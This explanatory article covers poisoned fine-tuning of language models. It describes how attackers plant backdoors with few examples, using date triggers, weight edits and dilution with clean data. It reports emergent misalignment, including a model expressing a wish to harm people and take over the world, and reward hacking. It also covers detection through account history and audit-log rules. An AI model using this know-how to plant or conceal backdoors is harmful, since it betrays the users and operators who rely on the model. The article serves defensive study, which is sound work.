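# Detecting and Preventing Poisoned Fine-Tuning of AI Models

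## What a fine-tuning pipeline is and who can poison it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. A bank might fine-tune a general model to sort complaints, and a hospital might fine-tune one to draft letters in its house style. In poisoned fine-tuning, someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as that person wants, usually without the knowledge of the people who will rely on it. This is one form of data poisoning, which has an entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates. The entry covers adding, removing and relabelling examples, and tampering with the feedback a model learns from.

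A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. During fine-tuning, a program feeds the model a question from the examples, calculates how probable the model made each word of the example answer, and shifts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. It repeats this for every example, often several times. The calculation is the same for good and bad examples, so whoever controls the examples has some control over the model. Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to gain such control.

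### One job, from data to deployment

For example, a retailer might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. It picks 5,000 examples from years of conversations between customers and its human support staff. It has no training hardware, so it uses a provider, a company that lets customers fine-tune models on the provider's servers. Each run is a fine-tuning job, which consists of one base model, one dataset, some settings and the account that started it. The person, organisation or service account that starts the job is the submitter. Record-keeping varies widely between companies, and the records described below are those that an ordinary cloud set-up keeps by default or can keep if someone turns them on.

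The work starts with collecting data. An analyst exports conversations from the help-desk system, removes names and card numbers, discards the conversations that aren't useful and saves the rest as a file of questions and answers. A careful company keeps the export query, the ticket number behind each conversation and the name of everyone who edited the file. It also keeps a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Together these records are the data's provenance, a verifiable account of where it came from and who changed it. Provenance is probably the easiest record to neglect, since nothing breaks when it is missing.

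Submitting the job leaves a better trail almost by default. An engineer uploads the file, chooses the base model, sets a few numbers, such as how many times to train on the data, and starts the job. The provider's audit log, a time-stamped record of who did what in a computing account, can then show which account or access key was used, from which network address, when, and on which file.

Training takes minutes or hours and needs no human involvement. The provider's system regularly records the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. The loss is an average, so a few odd conversations among 5,000 barely change it and are hard to spot in the loss curve.

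Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, or a small set of adjustments that sits on top of the base model. The provider either stores the result and gives the retailer a name for calling it, or hands over a file. A record linking the saved model to the job that produced it, together with a hash of the file, lets anyone check later that the model in use is the one that came out of training. This check matters because an attacker can change the model without touching the training data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method that plants hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten of a model's rarely active internal units, with no retraining.

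Then the retailer tests the model with questions held back from training, compares its answers with the base model's, and perhaps tries some requests the assistant should refuse. A release check is any test or approval that a model must pass before deployment. It should produce a record of the questions, the answers, the scores and the name of whoever signed off.

Deployment is when customers start using the new model. The deployment log records the time, the version, and the person or script that made the switch. After that, the retailer also collects real conversations and complaints, which are the last places where a problem can be found.

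### What an attacker wants

Anand distinguishes nontargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse in general, from targeted attacks, which aim to make it produce particular outputs the attacker chooses. Testing tends to expose a model that has become worse at everything, but it is much less likely to expose a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, the retailer's assistant might answer every test question correctly and send customers to a fraudulent payment page only when their message contains a certain phrase.

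A trigger can be as ordinary as a date. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) describes the researchers' example of an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent works normally until the clock passes midnight into 2027, then runs the attacker's command. Tests run in 2026 would not activate the trigger unless the testers changed the clock.

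### Four attackers

The attacker may be the customer, in which case the attack is called malicious fine-tuning. It requires no break-in. The attacker opens an account, pays, and uploads examples that teach the model to do what the provider forbids. In the running example, the supposed retailer would be the attacker and the provider the defender. This attacker controls the dataset, the settings and the use of the finished model, but not the provider's servers or checks. The provider can't trust the retailer's internal records as evidence, because the attacker writes them. It has to work from what it can see itself, which is the account's history, the uploaded file and the tuned model.

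An outsider, by contrast, may poison the training data without ever touching the pipeline. The retailer trains on conversations with customers, so an outsider can contribute data by becoming a customer. An outsider can also publish a dataset that the retailer adds to its own 5,000 conversations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as supply-chain attacks on AI coding agents, which can, among other things, lead to running an attacker's code. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, says more broadly that poisoning turns ordinary habits, such as scraping public data and reusing open models, into routes of attack. Some outsiders are open about their aims, such as the activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, who hope to make those products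 useless. In all these cases the fine-tuning job looks normal because a trusted employee submits it in good faith.

An employee with pipeline rights can tamper with more of the pipeline than either. Depending on the role, the employee could edit the file after review, start a job, swap the saved model, loosen a test or approve a release. The employee's sign-ins are genuine, so they don't trigger alarms designed to catch intruders. Inspecting the finished model may not help much either. Banerjee warns that poisoned examples can compromise a model's outputs without leaving an obvious trace in the model itself. The evidence is more likely to be in the audit log, under the employee's own name, if the employee cannot edit the log.

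Someone who steals an account gains its permissions and its good reputation. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines real attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders harvested credentials. MITRE describes a case in which researchers found access tokens for OpenAI and for Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, on unprotected computing clusters. An intruder could have used the Hugging Face tokens to replace an organisation's models. Both reports mention cryptocurrency mining, so the intruders seem to have had more immediate aims than poisoning models. Sometimes an attacker would not need a password. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a 2023 exercise that found over 8,000 misconfigured private software registries open to the internet, about 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them.

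| Attacker | What they can touch | Where signals appear | Where little or nothing appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who submits harmful data | Own dataset, job settings, use of the tuned model | Account history, uploaded examples, behaviour of the tuned model | Intrusion alarms |
| Outsider whose data the company collects | Some of the examples, or a public dataset or base model that the company downloads | Origin of the data, the examples themselves, behaviour of the tuned model | Submitter's record and audit log, which show a trusted employee and a routine job |
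| Employee with pipeline rights | Whatever the role allows, from the dataset to the release | Audit log, file changes after review, unusual timing | Sign-in alarms, and any record that the employee maintains |
| Thief of an account | Whatever the account allows | Sign-ins from new places or devices, new access keys, jobs out of pattern | Checks on the submitter's past, which belongs to the real owner |

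Vectra AI, which sells intrusion detection, summarizes its advice as "The poison is invisible. The intrusion that plants it is not." Watching for intrusions works well against only one attacker in the table, the thief. It works partly against the employee, who doesn't need to break in, and doesn't help against a paying customer or an outsider whose text the retailer chose to collect.

### Harm without an attacker

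Many fine-tuned models go wrong without being attacked. If 300 of the retailer's 5,000 conversations date from before a change in its returns policy, the assistant will learn to promise refunds that the retailer no longer offers. This is a problem of bad data, which the retailer can fix by maintaining its data more carefully.

A less obvious accident can happen even when every example is accurate and polite. The base model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is itself a product of training, and further training on harmless material can wear it down. An assistant that has seen 5,000 examples of staff cheerfully doing what customers ask may become readier to do what anyone asks. Tuning can also have effects well after the fact: Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model trained to give insecure coding advice that later caused further trouble. (The data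 there was bad by design, so the case is a warning about side effects and not an example of harmless tuning.)

Not every definition of poisoning requires intent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, defines data and model poisoning to include an "unsafe process", as quoted by Vectra AI. That definition is reasonable for someone who only has to keep a faulty model away from customers, but it is far too broad for someone deciding whether to ban a customer or investigate an employee. A tuned model that has lost its safeguards looks much the same whether its submitter was malicious or unlucky, so testing the model cannot show intent. The account's history, the origin of the data and the record of who changed what are more likely to show it.

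Accidents also make detectors look worse. A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious jobs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. If a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, a detector that flags 8 of the 10 has a detection rate of 80%. If it also flags 20 of the 990 harmless jobs, its false positive rate is about 2%, but 20 of the 28 jobs it flags are harmless. If 100 of the 1,000 jobs were malicious, about four out of five jobs flagged by the same detector would be malicious, so its usefulness depends heavily on how common malicious jobs are.

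### How often it happens

Nobody seems to know how common malicious fine-tuning jobs are. No provider appears to have published a count of the ones it has caught, and no independent body has estimated their share of all fine-tuning jobs.

In September 2025 IO, which sells a security compliance platform, announced that 26% of the UK and US organisations it surveyed had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. The survey firm Censuswide polled 3,001 security managers, according to the full report, ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine repeated the figure in its headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

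This figure is hard to take at face value because it implies about 780 victims in one sample in one year. MITRE's entire catalogue held only 68 case studies of attacks on AI of every kind when Vectra AI counted them in the summer of 2026, and many of those were researchers' exercises. Companies hide embarrassing incidents, which could explain part of the gap. But managers can report only the poisoning that their organisation noticed or suspects, and poisoning is difficult to notice. The figure also counts organisations rather than training jobs, and it covers training data for AI systems in general, which need not involve fine-tuning a language model. It may be better evidence of how worried security managers are about attacks than of how often attacks happen.

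Vectra AI looked for figures on the incidence of poisoning in the SANS 2026 AI Survey, Stanford's 2026 AI Index and published survey research from Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and found none. Its failure to find a figure is more believable because a security vendor has an incentive to publish alarming numbers. The word "poison" does not appear in the 64-page Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 from the World Economic Forum and Accenture.

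Poisoning has been documented outside research, but the cases are old and none involved fine-tuning a large language model. In each, outsiders fed bad data to a system that learned from public input. MITRE grades training data poisoning as "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. One such incident involved Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users organised to feed it abuse, it began to repeat the abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Another, dated 2020, involved VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspected malware. An unknown party submitted many machine-made variants of one ransomware program, some of which could not run but were still labelled as ransomware. Vectra AI also reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late 2017 and early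 2018. MITRE has a separate entry for poisoning a model, which lists further fine-tuning as a method, and gives it the lower grade "Demonstrated".

Two more recent incidents were attacks on computers through AI files, and neither taught a model anything. In May 2026, researchers found that a model package at the top of Hugging Face's trending list contained a program that stole passwords. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own machines. Microsoft told reporters that it had not seen attackers use its weight-editing method. The closest public case to an insider attack came in 2024, when ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The intern sabotaged a training effort but did not plant a behaviour in a product.

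There is no well-documented public case of an attacker poisoning a commercial language model through a fine-tuning job. This is only limited reassurance, because the victim of a working backdoor has nothing to report until someone uses the trigger, and even then may mistake the result for an ordinary model error. The usual registers of security problems would not catch it either. Vectra AI points out that the public database of software vulnerabilities has almost no entries for corrupted training data, because corrupted data is not a flaw in a released version of a program.

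## How poisoned examples change a model

Researchers have no public case of a poisoned commercial language model to study, so they learn how poisoning works by deliberately poisoning models and measuring what changes.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are worst. If the base model already gives the next word of an example answer a probability of 95%, training raises that word's score in proportion to the remaining 5%. If the probability were only 1%, the increase would be about 20 times as large. Most of the retailer's 5,000 conversations contain polite replies much like those the base model would write anyway, so each changes the model little. A poisoned answer is usually one the base model would hardly ever give, so it changes the model more.

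Clean examples can cancel out poisoned ones if they show the right answer to the same kind of question. But a backdoor's trigger is typically something ordinary customers don't type. If 50 training conversations contain the trigger and 4,950 don't, none of the 4,950 shows the model what to do when it appears.

### Count or share?

Earlier researchers usually measured an attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because even a tiny share of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant.

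In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

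That experiment poisoned pretraining, the model's initial training, and had the crude goal of producing gibberish. The same researchers also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to the retailer's case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the backdoor's success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows at all.

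The number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this with a different attack, in which poisoned examples make a model reveal other people's training data. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced between 6.5% and 7.5% of that data almost word for word, and the rate stayed in that range as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

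The number of poisoned examples needed can still vary. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. It also depended on the model and on when the poisoned examples appeared in training. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. A defender therefore can't pick a number such as 50 and treat anything below it as safe.

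The poisoned models also appeared safe without the trigger. One Llama model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests containing a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly would probably have noticed nothing.

### What a 1% threshold would miss

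A natural rule for a provider is to reject a dataset if more than 1% of its examples look suspicious. The table shows the result of applying this rule to the 50 to 90 poisoned examples in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, if the same range holds for a dataset of the retailer's size.

| Examples in dataset | Most the rule allows | 50 poisoned examples | 90 poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
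| 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 9% | Rejected |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 1.8% | Rejected only if there are more than 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.9% | Accepted |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.09% | Accepted |

The rule works only on small datasets. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, it would allow more than ten times as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needed.

This assumes a perfect screen, which flags every poisoned example and nothing else. If the screen caught only half of the poisoned examples, it would flag 45 of the 90 in the retailer's dataset. That is 0.9% of the dataset, so the dataset would pass. If the screen also wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless examples, a clean dataset of 100,000 would have about 500 flags, and 90 poisoned examples would add at most 90 more. The total would still be under 1%, and most of the flags would be mistakes.

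Switching to a fixed limit, such as 20 flagged examples, would not solve the problem, because every large dataset would exceed it. It makes more sense to read the flagged examples. Someone who reads 590 flagged conversations can notice that 90 of them share an odd phrase, a pattern that the percentage of flagged examples would not show.

### Narrow examples, broad effects

Counting suspicious examples can also miss danger, because ordinary-looking examples can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, 31.8% of the model's answers to 330 requests it should have refused got the worst possible score for harm. Mixing in 250 examples of good safety behaviour, such as refusals, lowered this to 21.8%,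 but 1,000 did no better. That model is now very old, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 finding by Rim and colleagues that harmless tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in one common type of model.

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from weakened refusals, since the bad behaviour spreads far beyond requests that the model should have refused. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world. On 48 questions chosen in advance, 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The headline figure of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers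 picked afterwards for their interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. One of their 240 prompts was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but tracked the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

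The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it both times, and both had over 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill that the training was meant to teach. Early stopping is therefore an easy precaution against accidents, though one of the early-stopped models still misbehaved like its fully trained version when given adversarial prompts.

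Smaller models are also at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. Researchers have not settled on an explanation for why narrow examples change a model's behaviour so broadly. One clue is that separately trained misaligned models seem to be similar internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the internal components most involved in the behaviour, and three of the top five are the same in every model it covers.

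The narrow examples don't have to be bad. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer questions about birds with obsolete names from an 1838 book. It then took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects too. This is weird generalisation, in which a model draws a much broader lesson from its training than the examples seem to contain. Each answer was a real historical name for a bird, so a reviewer looking for harmful content would have approved them all.

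Mixing good examples with bad ones can hide the problem instead of fixing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

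In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a message about a fishing trip were misaligned. Although nobody had chosen a trigger, the model had learned to behave differently around the subject of the bad examples. A general safety test is therefore not enough for the retailer, and some test questions should resemble each kind of conversation in the training data.

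### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A reviewer who knows about programming can recognise insecure code, but the training examples in subliminal learning show no visible sign of the trait they pass on. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and get it to write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tune another copy, the student, on that text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that picked up the cat obsession from lists of numbers and began to write cat puns, although the lists never mentioned cats.

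Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, trained each student on 10,000 examples. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), they had discarded between 23% and 38% of the number lists because they were in the wrong format, so leftover words in the data don't explain the result. Ordinary prose can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers that preferred dolphins paraphrased text on other subjects, and students trained on the paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The increase was still 18.1 points when the text explicitly contradicted the preference.

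*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the student, nearly all of the effect disappeared. This would also explain why the teacher and student need to share a base model, a finding summarized in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). That paper also lists capabilities and backdoors among the things that can pass from teacher to student.

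*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms that subliminal learning occurs in some models, but the effect is much larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. Researchers also disagree about whether it is only a side effect of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of adjustments and leaving the original weights alone. Clarke and colleagues found evidence against this when they retrained all of a student's weights in nine runs. The student picked up the teacher's trait every time, though it later lost the trait in six of the runs.

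Preferences for animals are harmless, but *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites earlier work in which blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student, even after researchers had filtered out the examples that obviously showed them. The retailer would face this risk if it used another model to write some of its 5,000 conversations. Reading those conversations would not help much, but recording which model wrote each one probably would, because the retailer could then test that model directly.

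### When clean data strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that clean data can turn nearly harmless poison into a working backdoor. They named this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The main safety experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were small tasks in which the assistant games the marking criteria instead of doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Each began by telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, in the hope that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. In this experiment, the instruction served as the trigger. The clean examples were the original model's answers to other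 tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

Every training set had 970 examples, and only the proportion of poisoned ones changed. The researchers then asked each model 56 general questions, ten or more times each, and had another model judge the answers. With the inoculation prompt in place, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. A model trained only on poisoned examples did so 6.7% of the time. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. In other words, replacing four fifths of the poison with clean data more than doubled the harm. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, so a tester who didn't use the inoculation prompt would have seen nothing wrong. (These are the highest rates that each run reached during training, so they may be somewhat generous, but the researchers treated every mixture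 in the same way.)

The effect was much larger in their other experiments. In one, a teacher that had to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%. In the experiment with old bird names, adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones raised the rate of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9%. Adding clean examples also strengthened the effect of the poisoned ones in a small program that classifies handwritten digits.

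One proposed explanation uses a simple regression model. Either the kind of task or the trigger could account for a poisoned example's odd answer, and because the two always occur together in the poisoned data, that data can't show which is responsible. Fine-tuning favours the smallest change that fits the data. Since the task is a much stronger feature than a trigger such as a name or a phrase, the model links the odd answers mostly to the task, and they don't appear in ordinary chats, where the task is absent. If the training data also includes clean examples, which have the same task but normal answers, the task no longer explains the odd answers, so the model links them to the trigger.

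The formula for the share of the behaviour that the model attaches to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the task and the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. The 30 is there because training can't tell the task and the trigger apart, and clean data shrinks it.

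| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Kind of clean data | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | Same task | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Same task | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | Same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | Unrelated | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | Same task | 6% |

The last row shows that some minimum amount of poison is still necessary. The experiments broadly fit the formula. In the reward-hacking experiment, replacing the clean examples with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. But the formula is only approximate. It implies that poison alone never works, yet 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach the German trait to a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, without any clean data.

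This study's findings may not generalise far, because both language models were small, the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves, and almost all of the training used LoRA. Nobody has yet looked for the effect in a large commercial model. It also did not occur with a dataset of risky financial advice, because those examples made the model misbehave on their own. Similarly, the amount of clean data hardly mattered for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, where the poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly. Diluting poison with clean data seems to be dangerous mainly when the poison is too weak or ambiguous to work alone.

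An audit is more likely to clear this kind of poison than any other. Suppose the retailer buys 200 conversations from a contractor, and each begins with a line from the contractor's own template. A careful auditor might fine-tune a test model on those 200, find nothing wrong and approve them. But the retailer's other 4,800 conversations cover the same subjects without the template line, so they could supply the missing contrast. The auditor would need to test a model trained on all 5,000 conversations and include the template line in some of the questions. Data that passed an earlier audit needs the same test whenever the retailer adds new conversations to it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and other marks of origin before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested whether this works.

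## What the submitter's account and history reveal

Some poison is almost impossible to find by reading the examples, so a defender should also look at who submitted them. This helps most against malicious customers and account thieves, and hardly at all when an honest employee unknowingly submits data that an outsider poisoned.

### A customer's record

A provider can learn a fair amount about a customer before it opens the training file. Providers publish little about which signals they use for fine-tuning or how much each one counts, but these are the obvious candidates:

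| Signal | What it may suggest | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Someone opened it for an attack, perhaps after losing another account | Every customer starts with a new account |
| No verified identity or business | The submitter wants to stay anonymous | An expired document, or a customer who never needed to verify |
| Earlier jobs that the provider rejected | The submitter keeps trying to get harmful data accepted | Formatting errors, or honest data on a sensitive subject such as medicine |
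| Past policy violations | The submitter is willing to break the rules | One abusive user of the customer's product |
| Payment card, phone number or network address in common with a banned account | A banned customer has come back | A shared office, or a contractor with several clients |
| First fine-tuning job | Someone opened or stole the account for this purpose | A customer is trying the feature |

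The significance of a past rejection or a link between accounts depends on the details. A rejection for a misplaced bracket is no cause for concern, but three rejections for harmful content in one week would worry most reviewers. Two accounts that share a passport almost certainly belong to one person, while two that share a network address may belong to different people at the same university.

Even a useful signal can flag mostly honest people. Suppose again that 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are malicious, and that 200 of the 1,000 come from accounts less than a month old. If those 200 include 6 of the malicious jobs, a job from a new account is six times as likely to be malicious as one from an older account (3% against 0.5%). But the other 194 jobs from new accounts are harmless. That might justify checking new customers' data more closely, but not turning them away.

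### How providers tie activity to people

An account's history is only useful if the provider knows who owns the account. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks that customers may have to pass before using certain products or models. In business verification, OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records. In identity verification, a person photographs a passport or another government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify several. This limit makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new account.

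Failing verification is weak evidence of bad intent. OpenAI lists blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults among the common causes. On OpenAI's forum, CHENCHAOHSUN reported in *Requesting Staff Assistance* a lockout caused by a language mismatch in the software that reads documents. According to a reply, OpenAI did not support retries and its support staff could not reset the attempt. OpenAI now says that some customers may be able to retry or appeal. Customers who fail keep the access they already have, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't treat failure as proof of fraud.

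Verification identifies the customer but not the people who use the customer's product. The retailer's assistant may have thousands of users, but all their requests reach the provider from one account. A safety identifier is a code that the retailer attaches to each request to show which user it came from. This lets OpenAI block one abusive user instead of the whole retailer. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them.

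When OpenAI suspects abuse, it may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. OpenAI currently restricts individual identifiers for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

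Microsoft offers something similar on Azure, its cloud service. An application can attach a user's identity or network address to its requests, which lets an investigator link several alerts to one person.

All of this concerns requests to a model. A fine-tuning job comes from the retailer's own staff or software, so a safety identifier wouldn't show who started it. The identifiers are more useful after the tuned model is released. For example, if nearly all of its harmful answers go to the same few users, those users may know a trigger.

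### Signs of a stolen account

The retailer also needs to watch its own cloud accounts, mainly for departures from their usual behaviour, such as use from an unfamiliar network address. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* (2026) is a published rule for the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that raises an alert when someone successfully uses a long-lived access key from an address that has not appeared with that key in the past 10 days. The alert may mean that a thief has the key, but the owner may also be travelling, using a VPN or running a job from a new build machine.

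Unfamiliar software is a similar sign. Programs usually send a short description of themselves, called a user agent, with each request. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for user agents that its researchers associate with attackers and another for requests sent through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. A third alert covers changes in how people or programs normally reach an AI service, such as new software, a new address range or a new sign-in method. Microsoft warns that valid requests can trigger this third alert. A software upgrade would be a likely cause.

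The type of key matters too. A long-lived key works until someone replaces or deletes it, so a thief who finds one in an old file may be able to use it months later. Automated systems normally use temporary credentials, which expire on their own. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a rule that raises an alert when someone uses a long-lived key to list the models available on Bedrock, the AWS service for running and fine-tuning AI models, and then runs one within 15 minutes. Thieves do this to run expensive models at the owner's expense, but Elastic notes that a developer trying Bedrock for the first time can also trigger the alert.

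Refused requests can also be informative. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* detects failed attempts to unlock a model that the account doesn't yet use. The failure may come from a thief testing what a stolen identity can do, or from a new employee whose administrator forgot to grant the right permissions. A single refusal triggers the rule, so an analyst has to check whether there were more.

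These signals depend on what the log records. Graeber reports in *Artificial authentication* that Azure's logs always identify a caller who uses Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra ID, but not one who uses an API key (a kind of long-lived password for programs). The standard log also hides the last part of the caller's network address. Graeber therefore recommends using Entra ID everywhere, so that any request made with an API key stands out. A company that needs API keys can keep them in a vault that logs each retrieval, then investigate any request that has no matching retrieval. Graeber's log samples date from October 2024, so some details may have changed.

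### How an audit-log rule works

Elastic sells software for searching logs, and it publishes its detection rules openly. Its closest rule to the problem of poisoned models is Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* (2026), which it released in June. The rule watches four events in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log:

| Event | What someone has done |
|---|---|
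| CreateModelImportJob | Started to import a model into Bedrock |
| CreateCustomModelDeployment | Deployed a custom model |
| CreateMarketplaceModelEndpoint | Set up a model from the AWS marketplace for applications to call |
| RegisterMarketplaceModelEndpoint | Registered a marketplace model with Bedrock |

Elastic searches the last six minutes of the log every five minutes, and the extra minute reduces the chance of missing an entry that arrives late. The rule raises a medium-severity alert for each Bedrock entry that records one of the four events, unless the attempt failed.

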